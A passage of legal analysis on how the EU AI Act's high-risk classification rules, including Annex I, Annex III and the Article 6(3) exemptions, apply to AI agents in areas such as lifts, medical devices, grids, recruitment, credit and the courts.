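Suppose a firm sells an agent that plans maintenance for lifts. The agent reads sensor data, orders spare parts and books technicians. EU law requires a notified body to take part in assessing every new lift, so the second condition is met. The remaining question is whether the agent is a safety component.

If the agent only schedules visits at the intervals prescribed in the lift's manual, its purpose is service efficiency, and it is probably not high-risk. The answer changes if the agent uses brake data to predict how long the pads will last. The European Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting a need for maintenance where neglect may lead to physical harm. It makes no difference that a technician does the repair, because the technician comes only when the agent requests a visit.

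Even the simpler agent might fail dangerously, for instance by omitting a lift from its list for a year. Whether that failure "would endanger" passengers depends on what else would catch it. The provider can reasonably argue that it would not if the lift sends its own warning to the control room or an inspector visits every six months regardless. That argument is weak if the building's owner has left the whole task to the agent.

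The agent must also be a component of the lift. It need not be physically installed, since the Commission includes add-ons, software updates and remote services. A lift manufacturer's own remote monitoring service easily counts as a component. An independent contractor's planning tool that collects fault codes from twenty brands of lift is harder to describe as part of any one lift. The Commission says in the draft that a safety component "is, or is intended to be, part of a product", but does not explain how closely a remote service must be tied to the product. An agent that can take a lift out of service by itself is much closer to being a part of the lift than one that emails the contractor's office.

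### Clinical agents as medical devices

An agent can also be the regulated product itself. The European Commission says this applies when the system is on the market independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under one of the laws in Annex I. Such an agent does not have to be a safety component to meet this part of the test, so its provider cannot rely on Article 6(1a). Calling a clinical agent an "assistant" does not change this.

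Medical software is the most important example. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body. An agent that reads a patient's blood results and recommends an insulin dose would therefore be high-risk. It would still be high-risk if a doctor approved each dose, because the device class depends on what the software is for.

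An agent that books appointments and types up dictated letters has no medical purpose and is not a medical device. Many hospital products are harder to classify. A tool that summarises a patient's records could be simple office software, but if its provider promises that it will highlight signs of sepsis, the summary is meant to inform a diagnosis. That feature can bring the agent under medical device law and, through it, into the high-risk class.

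The rule on broadly marketed systems has less effect here than in recruitment. An office agent sold for "any task" may be able to interpret a blood test, but the European Commission accepts that Article 6(1) does not extend product laws to new products. Medical device law determines whether the agent is a medical device, using its own definition of intended purpose. If the provider advertises medical uses, the agent will still fall under that definition.

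Medical devices fall under Section A of Annex I, so the provider of a high-risk clinical agent must meet the Act's requirements directly, as part of the assessment under medical device law. To reduce overlap, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching duty in the AI Act can be limited. These delegated acts must not lower the overall level of protection.

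### Factory robots after the machinery change

The European Parliament and Council have moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law. The classification rule in Article 6(1) still applies, but the Act's provisions on data, documentation and human oversight do not apply directly. An agent that controls a factory robot can therefore be a high-risk AI system under the Act, even though nearly all of its manufacturer's resulting duties are set out in machinery law.

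That law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add AI requirements to it through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and reporting serious incidents. The list does not include the AI Act's duties for deployers, so a factory that uses a high-risk robot may have fewer AI-specific duties than a hospital that uses a high-risk clinical agent.

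EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the change as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, and adds that its effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. This view is right for now. If the Commission adopts weak rules or adopts them late, robots will still be classified as high-risk but little AI-specific law will apply to them, although the general safety requirements for machines will still apply.

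The move doesn't change the test for being high-risk, and the second condition is hard for machinery to meet. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (not Annex I of the AI Act) lists the machines that may need an outside check. Part A machines always need one, but the manufacturer of a Part B machine may assess it alone if it follows a suitable harmonised standard. A UK government memorandum in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, confirms that machines in neither part are outside Article 6(1). EU machinery law still applies in Northern Ireland. After talking to industry, the UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk test at present.

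Part A has six categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Two of them concern AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. How many agents this covers depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". The phrase most obviously describes a system that keeps learning after installation. Intertek (2025), a testing company, suggests that it may also cover a model that stayed fixed after training, because the model's complex behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, most safety components based on machine learning would need an outside check.

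Intertek sells certification and would gain from the wider reading, but its point about unpredictability has some merit, since a fixed model can still behave in ways its maker did not expect. However, nearly every machine-learning system has gone through training, so under the wider reading the word "self-evolving" would exclude almost none of them. Agents also complicate the narrower reading. An agent may run on a fixed model but keep notes from past shifts and act differently because of them. Because this behaviour changes without anyone reprogramming the agent, it could reasonably count as partially self-evolving.

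An agent might plan a robot arm's movements in a car factory while a separate, much simpler system cuts the power when a person comes near. If the agent fails, the arm may swing the wrong way, but the separate system should stop it before it hits anyone. The agent performs no safety function, so it is unlikely to put the robot in Part A, and its provider can argue that its failure would not endanger people. If the manufacturer removes the separate system and relies on the agent to detect people, the agent takes on a safety function. The robot then probably belongs in Part A if the agent also keeps learning while in use.

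The AI Act and the European Union's machinery rules define "safety component" differently, so manufacturers should not use the machinery definition to classify an agent under the AI Act. Under the machinery rules, a safety component must be sold separately, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. Neither limit applies under the AI Act. The European Commission treats the definition in Article 3(14) as independent of the product laws, so an agent that a robot cannot work without can still be a safety component for classification.

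### Critical infrastructure in Annex III

Point 2 of Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems can count as high-risk even if they are not part of a regulated product and do not require an outside assessment. Recital 55 gives the reason for listing them: their failure may put life and health at risk "at large scale" and seriously disrupt ordinary life.

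In the draft, the European Commission interprets this entry narrowly, treating a system as a safety component of critical infrastructure "only if" it performs one of six functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting a need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, or controlling or supervising another safety system. In each case, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Systems that merely inform, support or optimise do not qualify. The Commission also considers whether a backup could prevent the harm.

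This list omits the failure test. That omission was already hard to reconcile with Article 3(14), and the July amendments have made it harder. Article 6(1b) provides that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", and it does not limit that rule to regulated products. The Commission can cite Recital 55, which describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people and property around it. But a recital helps to interpret an article and cannot override it. The final guidelines should either apply the failure test to infrastructure or explain why it does not apply.

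Recital 55 creates another problem for agents because it describes safety components of critical infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits that description, since a data centre can run without one, but an agent that runs a water network does not, because the network stops when the agent stops. Read literally, the recital would exclude the agents the public depends on most. The Commission applies the idea inconsistently. It describes a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as an additional safety component that is not needed for managing the bridge, but it excludes a tool for analysing traffic flow partly because traffic systems can function without it.

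The Commission also reads the Act's definition of critical infrastructure as covering only organisations that a Member State has identified as critical entities under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same agent can therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local one. Providers may not know which customers have this status, and the Commission says that customers do not have to reveal it. An operator can require a compliant system in its contract, or the provider can build to the high-risk standard from the start. A provider that sells mainly to large utilities would be unwise to assume that none of them is a critical entity.

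Systems used solely for cybersecurity are outside point 2. The Commission's examples include decoy systems that lure attackers, tools that detect unauthorised access and tools that identify suspicious email addresses. An agent that only monitors a gas company's network for intruders is outside point 2, but the exclusion does not cover one that also closes valves when pressure rises. The exclusion comes from Recital 55 and applies only to infrastructure. The Commission accepts that a cybersecurity part of a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people.

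An agent that responds to an attack by cutting power to a pumping station is harder to classify. Its purpose is cybersecurity, but a false alarm would stop the pumps. The recital supports excluding it from the high-risk category, while Article 6(1b) supports including it if losing the pumps would endanger people. Since the article is binding and the recital is not, the provider should treat the agent as high-risk unless a backup keeps the water flowing.

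### An agent that balances an electricity grid

The supply and use of electricity must match at every moment. A balancing agent might predict demand, buy reserve power, charge or discharge batteries and, in an emergency, disconnect some customers. The European Commission's examples support different conclusions about whether an agent that does all of this is a safety component.

| System | High-risk under the draft? | The Commission's reasoning |
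|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors and supports critical functions |
| Warns the grid control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | There is no direct link between the system and potential harm |
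| Predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines | No | Other safety systems work independently |

Forecasting and buying power are probably not enough to make the agent high-risk under the draft. The Commission excludes the imbalance forecast even though it accepts that errors could affect grid stability and cause supply faults. Its distinction between two systems that alert grid operators to anomalies is less clear. It classes the one that supports shutdown decisions as high-risk, but not the one that helps operators prevent outages. The best explanation is that safe operation depends more on the first system, but the Commission does not give the facts needed to check this.

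The case for classifying an agent as a safety component is stronger when it controls equipment directly. The Commission excludes the outage-warning system partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the control centre more options. That reason does not apply to an agent that disconnects customers or discharges batteries without human approval. Autonomy is not a formal criterion in Article 6, but it affects the result here because an agent that acts directly is more closely linked to the harm. This appears to conflict with the Commission's general statement that human involvement does not affect classification under Annex III. The two positions are consistent only if the operator's role helps to show what function the system performs.

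The provider's best defence would be protection that works independently of the agent. Grids have devices that automatically disconnect overloaded lines, and if these still work when the agent fails, a bad decision may cause a blackout without damaging equipment. The Commission's focus on physical harm suggests that an interruption of service is not enough on its own to make an agent high-risk. But a long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home, and that danger should count under Article 6(1b). A balancing agent with direct control over a critical operator's grid is therefore probably high-risk, unless the provider can show that separate systems would prevent both physical damage and a prolonged loss of supply.

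### An agent that repairs faults in a data centre

Data centres and cloud services count as digital infrastructure, again only if a Member State has identified the operator as critical. An agent that restarts failed servers, moves work to healthy machines and closes support tickets is not high-risk under the draft. The European Commission excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise networks or predict load. A bad repair could take thousands of websites offline or destroy data, but the Commission says that immaterial damage is not enough and that there must be physical harm to people or property.

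The result changes when the agent can control the building's equipment. The Commission treats a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. An agent that diagnoses and resets those alarms would probably be supervising another safety system, which is one of the six functions. An agent that controls cooling or backup batteries is less clearly high-risk. If separate hardware shuts the batteries down before they overheat, the agent is mainly keeping the service running. If the agent can switch off that hardware to clear a fault, a mistake by the agent could start a fire.

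This agent's classification depends on both its access and its purpose. A provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk class can limit the agent to servers and software, deny it access to alarms and power systems, and state those limits in the agent's documentation. Advertising that the agent "fixes any fault in your data centre" would undermine the provider's case, because those faults would include a broken fire alarm. An operator that later gives the agent access to the alarm system may change the agent's purpose and take on the provider's duties.

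## Agents that evaluate people or support public decisions

The other seven areas of Annex III mostly concern different harms, such as losing a job, a loan or a university place because a system misjudged someone. Again, only the listed uses count, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive.

Employment deserves the most attention because companies already use AI tools widely in human resources. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects employment to be the most important part of Annex III for most of its clients.

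### Agents that find and interview candidates

Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In the European Commission's reading, recruitment starts when an employer or agency looks for possible applicants and lasts until the parties conclude a contract. One of the Commission's examples, which could easily be an agent, is a recruitment agency's tool that searches social media, job boards and CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist. The tool is high-risk even though the people on the shortlist may not know that the job exists.

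A system that evaluates job candidates can be high-risk even if it doesn't decide who gets the job. The European Commission considers it enough that the system "appreciably influences" the decision, for example by moving some applicants up the list. An interviewing agent that scores answers is therefore high-risk, including one that questions applicants through an avatar. An agent that asks a recruiter's fixed questions and passes on the recordings without comment is more likely to fall outside the high-risk category, because the Commission accepts that some tools merely present facts. That argument is weaker if the agent chooses its own follow-up questions, because it must then assess which answers were incomplete.

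An interviewing agent that infers nervousness from a candidate's face or voice may also breach the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

Whether an agent that buys job advertisements is high-risk depends on how it chooses the audience. The European Commission classes a system as high-risk if it selects social media users by characteristics such as age, education and browsing habits, because people outside the target group may never learn of the vacancy. An agent that advertises a warehouse job on a logistics website, where every visitor can see the advertisement, is outside point 4(a). An agent that promotes the employer in general without mentioning a vacancy is also outside it.

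Point 4 also protects self-employed people. The European Commission gives the example of an online platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers, which is high-risk because the ranking affects who gets future work. A purchasing agent that compares tenders is not high-risk merely because a sole trader might submit one, as long as it evaluates the proposal and not the person. If the agent marks down a bid because earlier customers found the bidder slow to reply, it is probably evaluating the person.

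The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) warns that an employer that creates its own agent to sift CVs or manage performance can become the agent's provider.

### Agents that manage workers

Point 4(b) covers AI systems used after hiring to make decisions about working terms, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. It applies to employees and many self-employed people, including platform workers.

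Under the European Commission's interpretation, a decision counts if it materially changes a worker's position, even if a manager formally makes it while relying significantly on the system's output. Refusing leave or substantially changing regular hours would count, but assigning desks or moving a lunch break within a shift would not. In one example, a tutoring platform automatically suspends self-employed tutors whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and later closes their accounts if their ratings do not improve. The Commission treats this as termination because the tutors can no longer work there.

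Many firms may want an agent to allocate tasks. Such an agent is high-risk if its criteria concern the worker rather than external facts. It can match jobs to people by availability, distance or a required qualification, such as a forklift permit, without becoming high-risk. The European Commission counts punctuality, speed of response, acceptance rates and customer ratings as criteria about the worker. So a law firm's system that distributes client matters using lawyers' billing hours and responsiveness to emails is high-risk, since the better assignments can lead to promotion.

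An agent can fall under point 4(b) without being explicitly told to assess workers. Suppose a repair company tells a dispatch agent to send each job to whichever technician will finish it soonest. If the agent sees only locations and free slots, it is outside point 4(b). If it can also read past job records, it may infer that one technician is slow and send her fewer jobs. The provider could argue that it never intended this, but that is hard to believe if it gave the agent the records and told it to minimise completion times. A provider that wants to stay outside point 4(b) should limit the agent's data as well as describe the permitted criteria.

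The European Commission reads Annex III's entry on employment broadly. The entry says "monitor and evaluate", but the Commission considers either one sufficient, so an agent that systematically tracks workers without rating them can be high-risk. Recital 57 gives good reason for this reading because it mentions workers' privacy, which constant tracking can harm without producing a score. But the Commission reads the entry on exams more narrowly, requiring a system both to monitor students and to detect prohibited behaviour. A provider could fairly question this difference in court.

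Whether a system is high-risk often depends on who sees the results. An assistant that warns an employee about sending a file to the wrong recipient is not high-risk under the draft if it alerts only that employee and is not designed to press them to work harder. The European Commission says the same of a tool that compares an employee's sales with the company average and shows the result only to the employee. If the employer adds a dashboard where managers can see the warnings or comparisons, the tool can no longer be excluded for this reason. Point 4(b) also does not cover systems that employers use exclusively for safety, to protect property or to meet external legal obligations, provided nobody also uses them to assess staff.

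### Lending, insurance and the limit to natural persons

Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. It clearly covers an agent that collects a borrower's bank statements, calculates their income and recommends whether to grant a mortgage. An agent that helps the borrower complete the application falls outside this entry, even if it explains how an answer might affect the chance of approval, because it takes no part in the lender's assessment. The entry exempts fraud detection, and the European Commission applies this exemption where detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. For example, an agent that looks for forged payslips is exempt even if the lender later uses its findings in the credit assessment.

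The European Commission counts a credit check under this entry only if it concerns an essential service, a condition the entry itself does not contain. It appears to take this from the title of point 5, which refers to "essential private services". Mortgages, ordinary loans, housing, electricity and phone contracts qualify, but premium credit cards, holiday loans and margin trading do not. A provider relying on this exclusion must be able to show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services, so an agent that handles both mortgages and holiday loans is high-risk.

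The words "natural persons" exclude agents that assess only companies, but an agent intended to assess both people and companies is still covered. The European Commission gives two answers on sole traders that are hard to reconcile. It says that sole traders and freelancers are natural persons even in their commercial activity. But in the example that follows, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data.

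The example is unconvincing, because the owner of an unincorporated business usually has to repay its debts personally. Refusing credit on the basis of business accounts affects that owner as much as refusing it on the basis of private bank statements. Until the guidelines are final, a provider would be safer treating sole traders as natural persons, whatever data the agent reads.

A similar problem arises when a company's owner backs its loan. The European Commission excludes the check on the owner from point 5(b) because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. But point 5(b) refers to the person whose creditworthiness the system evaluates, not the person who benefits from the loan, so a provider that relies on this exclusion takes some risk.

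Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. An underwriting agent that reads an applicant's age, medical history and occupation and recommends a premium is high-risk. According to the European Commission, an agent that processes health insurance claims is not high-risk, because checking whether a policy covers a treatment is neither risk assessment nor pricing. The entry does not mention claims, although refusing to pay for surgery can hurt a patient more than a higher premium. Point 5(c) also excludes car and home insurance, but the Commission includes private long-term care insurance and some personal pensions.

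### Public benefits and emergency calls

Under point 5(a), a system is high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, are meant to use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission counts as high-risk an agent-like tool that analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to an official. A tool that only flags possibly fraudulent claims is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. The credit-scoring rule, by contrast, exempts fraud detection. A system that only identifies which office should handle a claim is not covered by point 5(a).

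An agent that assists officials can be high-risk or exempt, depending on the questions it answers. The European Commission treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's claim for care benefits. If the chatbot only looks up facts in the file, such as the claimant's age, it can qualify for the exemption for minor tasks. Because an official could ask the same agent both kinds of question, the provider should assume that the agent is high-risk unless the provider restricts it to looking up facts.

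The phrase "on behalf of" prevents authorities from avoiding the rules by outsourcing. The European Commission says a private body acts on behalf of an authority if the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked it to support that activity in specific cases. A body does not act on an authority's behalf if it acts voluntarily or to meet its own legal duties. For example, accountants who use AI to meet their legal duty to detect money laundering are not acting on behalf of the police.

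Point 5(a) of Annex III covers agents used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. A contractor that decides housing benefit claims for a city therefore needs an agent that meets the Act's high-risk requirements. A charity that uses an agent to tell tenants what they can claim can remain outside point 5(a), even if its agent applies the same rules to the same income figures. If the city then asks the charity to screen applicants before they can apply, the charity begins to act on the city's behalf. The entries on policing, migration and the courts are also limited to use by or on behalf of authorities. Those on employment, credit and education have no such limit, so a private school's grading agent can be high-risk.

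Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients. This includes a voice agent that listens to waiting callers and flags life-threatening cases for staff, even if a person decides whom to help first. The European Commission also includes a chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. Point 5(d) does not cover an agent that transcribes calls and picks out keywords without classifying the calls, or one that books ordinary medical appointments.

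It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant is high-risk when somebody describes chest pain to it. The European Commission suggests using the definition of emergency communication from EU telecoms law, which covers contact with an official answering point, including by text or video. Under that definition, a message to the assistant is not an emergency call. The answer could change if the provider advertises the assistant as a way to decide whether to send an ambulance.

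### Admission, grading and exams

Annex III lists four uses in education. Point 3(a), on admission, covers an agent that reads school records and test scores and recommends which applicants a university should accept. It does not cover an agent that answers applicants' questions about deadlines and entry requirements. The European Commission also excludes tools that suggest courses to pupils based on their stated interests, because the pupils decide themselves where to apply.

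Whether a tutoring agent is high-risk depends mainly on whether its assessments affect a student's grades. Point 3(b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which the European Commission limits to assessments that count towards a final grade, qualification or similar result. An agent that corrects practice exercises and adjusts their difficulty is therefore not covered, but it would be if it also wrote a graded report after each unit and the teacher used those reports to set the final mark. Because the agent's daily work with the student can be the same whether or not the reports count towards the mark, the provider should state whether teachers may use them for that purpose. A language-learning agent used by choice is also not covered, unless it leads to an officially recognised certificate.

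Point 3(c) concerns the level of education a person will receive or can access. An agent that tells a college whether to place a student in a beginner or advanced class is high-risk, but one that suggests courses only to the student is not.

Exam monitoring falls under point 3(d), which applies only to tests. An agent that watches students' webcams and keystrokes during an online exam is high-risk, but one that checks homework for plagiarism is not. The European Commission reasons that students write homework unsupervised and that the check involves no live monitoring. This reading fits the words "during tests", even though an accusation of plagiarism can be just as serious for the student. If the agent also lowers the mark for copied passages, the provider should consider point 3(b), because the agent is helping to determine the grade.

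### Judges and voters

Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. An agent that reads the file, finds relevant precedents and drafts a judge's reasoning is high-risk. Searching a database by keyword or area of law is not covered, because the European Commission distinguishes retrieving sources from drawing conclusions from them. A search agent becomes high-risk when it selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case and suggests how those precedents apply. Point 8(a) does not cover agents that anonymise judgments or check whether somebody has paid the court fee.

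The entry also covers alternative dispute resolution, meaning the settlement of disputes outside the courts, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An agent that helps an arbitrator decide a commercial dispute is high-risk because arbitral awards are generally binding. An agent that helps a mediator is usually not covered, because the parties can reject a settlement. The European Commission considers it enough that the outcome binds one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute. A shop's own complaints agent is unlikely to be covered, even if it can order refunds, because the shop is a party to the dispute and not an impartial body.

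Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to the system's output. A party's chatbot that tries to win over voters meets both conditions, and so does an AI application that recommends the party closest to a voter's views. The European Commission excludes systems that schedule rallies or draft slogans for party staff to review and deliver. The exclusion for drafting slogans may not apply to an agent that also posts them on the party's social media accounts, because voters then see its output directly.

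General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission says point 8(b) does not cover them if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral information. It also says that a system must be "specifically intended" to affect voters, and it excludes general recommender systems that influence them incidentally. This intent requirement is closer to the text of point 8(b), so a lack of safeguards probably does not make an assistant high-risk by itself. Safeguards are best understood as evidence of the provider's intent, and they matter most if the provider markets the assistant for any task.

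### Biometrics, policing and migration

Emotion recognition is the biometric use in point 1 most likely to affect ordinary commercial agents. The European Commission classes a call centre system as high-risk if it infers anger from customers' voices, even if the only result is a transfer to a human. Point 1 does not cover a system that infers anger from typed words, because text content is not biometric data. It does cover remote identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database, and sorting people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. It does not cover unlocking a phone with the owner's face.

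Point 6 applies to five uses by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. An agent that assesses whether a witness's statement is credible is high-risk, while one that translates, indexes and searches documents without judging their reliability is not. The European Commission also classifies agents that profile people to identify potential suspects as high-risk, but not those that predict where burglaries may happen without linking the prediction to individuals.

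Point 7 covers migration authorities. An agent is high-risk if it looks for inconsistencies in an asylum seeker's account and reports them to the official examining the case. The European Commission excludes systems that answer applicants' common questions, direct them to the right form or book appointments. An agent that a refugee organisation uses to help applicants prepare would normally fall outside point 7 too, because the organisation is not acting on the authority's behalf.

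### Common agents that are usually outside

Many popular agents do not match any use listed in Annex III, provided that their materials do not present them as suitable for everything. Small changes in what an agent does, or for whom, can still bring it under the Annex.

| Agent | Usual reason it is outside | Change that could bring it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping or booking agent | It chooses products, flights or hotels | It ranks self-employed workers or checks a shopper's credit |
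| Coding agent | It writes and tests software | It reports to managers on individual programmers |
| Customer-service agent | It answers questions and arranges refunds | It infers callers' emotions from their voices |
| Job seeker's application agent | It works for the candidate | It sends suitability scores to employers |
| Lawyer's research agent | It works for a party to the case | Its provider also offers it to judges or arbitrators |

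A household agent that compares local plumbers by their reviews and hires the best one may be evaluating people, unlike an agent that books a flight. It closely resembles the platform in the European Commission's example, which was high-risk because its ranking affected self-employed people's livelihoods. One household's choice has little effect on a plumber's career, and point 4 concerns employment and access to self-employment, not everyday purchases. But if a million households use the same agent, its ranking could matter as much as the platform's. The final guidelines should explain whether point 4 covers agents that act for the customer. Until they do, a provider that advertises its agent for hiring tradespeople cannot safely assume that point 4 does not apply.

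The European Commission does not classify a business travel tool as high-risk if it only suggests flights and hotels to employees, who may choose something else within company policy. If the tool also gives managers a ranking of employees by how often they break that policy, it probably monitors behaviour under point 4(b) of Annex III.

A coding agent stays outside the high-risk category even when it writes part of a credit-scoring program. Its purpose is to produce software, and the finished program is a separate system that needs its own classification. An agent that reviews code supports programmers when it points out their errors to them, but if it compiles each programmer's errors for an annual appraisal, it is evaluating their performance. A customer-service agent raises the same issue if it rates the human staff who take over its calls.

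The European Commission excludes tools that help candidates tailor their CVs or find suitable vacancies from the high-risk category, because the candidate controls them and they operate outside the employer's selection process. It does not discuss agents that also submit applications, but the same reasoning should normally apply, since sending an application does not evaluate the applicant on the employer's behalf. The classification changes if a job platform offers the agent to candidates but also shares its match scores with recruiters. It also changes if an employment agency's staff use such a system to decide which vacancies to show job seekers, a use that the Commission classes as high-risk.

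Agents used by lawyers fall outside point 8(a) because the parties and their representatives do not act on behalf of the court. This holds even if the agent analyses the facts, predicts the ruling and drafts the submissions that the judge will read. The European Commission likewise considers that an expert may act on the court's behalf if appointed by the court, but not if appointed by a party. A provider that sells the same research agent to law firms and courts must treat it as high-risk if the agent analyses cases for judges. The agent stays outside point 8(a) if the provider sells it only to law firms and rules out judicial use.

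## The exemption for minor tasks and systems built from several agents

An agent can fall under a use listed in Annex III but perform only a minor task within it. A university might use one agent to sort applications by degree course and another to recommend whom to admit. Only the recommendation affects who gets a place. Article 6(3) exempts systems like the sorting agent from the high-risk class, which the European Commission calls the "filter" exemption.

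The exemption applies only to Annex III systems. If an agent is high-risk under Article 6(1), as a regulated product or a safety component of one, its provider cannot use the exemption even if the agent's task is trivial. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Agents that judge people will usually be profiling them, which rules out the exemption. The Commission also assesses connected agents together, which makes the exemption harder to get.

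### The four conditions

A system is exempt if it meets any of the four conditions in Article 6(3). All four are based on the idea that the system must not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. According to Recital 53, this means that the system has no impact on the substance of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Point (a) covers a narrow procedural task. Recital 53 lists turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicates as examples. The European Commission adds the example of a visa office tool that scans each file, converts it to text, puts the documents in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The tool would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled them "useful" or "less useful", or suggested what to do next. Scoring and ranking also go beyond a procedural task.

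BSA wants to move this limit. It argues that an agent performs a procedural task when it decides whether a job applicant has the required experience, if a recruiter set the criteria beforehand and reviews the result. This is hard to accept, because Annex III names filtering job applications as a high-risk use, and most filters apply criteria that somebody set beforehand. In its *Consultation Response* (2026), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, only asks the Commission to clarify whether a system may check for simple, objective requirements. Checking whether an applicant has attached a forklift permit needs no judgement, unlike deciding whether six years in a warehouse count as "relevant experience".

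Point (b) covers improving the result of a completed human activity. An agent can qualify if it corrects the language of a manager's finished report or points out that two paragraphs contradict each other. The European Commission also accepts tools that link a decision's conclusions to the evidence on file. It does not accept a tool that checks a decision and provides a substantially different one, and it says that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. This last limit is best read as allowing the agent to point out a contradiction as long as it leaves the correction to the manager. A stricter reading could exclude tools that find errors, since the manager might change the conclusion after seeing one.

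Point (c) covers detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. Recital 53 mentions a tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. In the European Commission's example, a public authority uses a system for quality assurance, to compare its officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones. The officials must have finished their assessment before the system starts. The system may only compare decisions, not derive criteria from old ones and propose a new result. Before anyone changes a decision, a person must properly review both the comparison and the evidence in the original case. Point (c) still lets a system play a larger part than the other conditions do, because the system's findings may lead a reviewer to replace the original decision.

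Point (d) covers preparing for an assessment that has not yet begun. The European Commission's example is a system that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the claim. A system that recommends a result or evaluates the case goes beyond preparation, so point (d) does not cover it.

The Commission also says that a preparatory output should be a "general input or factor". AFME objects that this could exclude systems that find information about a particular case, such as a missing document. The Commission's examples support AFME, since a chatbot that looks up a claimant's age in the file can qualify for the exemption. The better test is whether the system only finds a fact or also says what it means for the claim.

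It is disputed how far a system's material influence on decisions should determine whether it is high-risk. AFME argues that a system without such influence should never be high-risk. But Article 6(3) lists specific conditions, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so a provider must show that its agent meets one of them. According to CADE, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) instead wants a system with material influence to stay high-risk even if it appears to meet a condition. The Commission's draft is closer to CDT Europe's view, because it interprets the conditions narrowly and in light of whether the system influences decisions, but it does not require a separate risk assessment once a system meets a condition.

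### Why agents that judge people are usually profiling

Under Article 6(3), an AI system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission considers that AI systems always meet the requirement of automated processing.

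Profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person, so reading personal data is not enough. An agent profiles a job applicant if it concludes from the employment dates on her CV that she is likely to leave within a year, but not if it only copies the dates. The European Commission says that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. It also excludes a customs tool that rates the risk of consignments from their routing and payment method, because the tool evaluates goods rather than people.

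An agent that reads somebody's file and judges that person therefore meets the whole definition. For instance, an agent that reads a borrower's bank statements and reports that his income is unreliable has evaluated his economic situation, even if the report is one line long or a loan officer reads it first.

Agents may also profile people without being told to, because users often give them a goal and let them choose the method. For example, an agent built to chase missing documents in benefit claims might first contact the claimants who seem most likely to reply, which involves predicting their behaviour. The European Commission asks whether a provider intends the system to evaluate people, but Article 6(3) refers to a system that "performs" profiling. A provider should therefore test what the agent does with personal data before claiming the exemption, rather than rely on its own intentions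 alone.

A system that profiles people loses the exemption even if the person profiled is not the one whose case is being decided. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It could meet point (c), but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters. Similarly, a tool like the one in Recital 53's teacher example can stay exempt if it only shows that a set of grades is unusually low, but if it reports that the teacher is too strict, it is evaluating the teacher.

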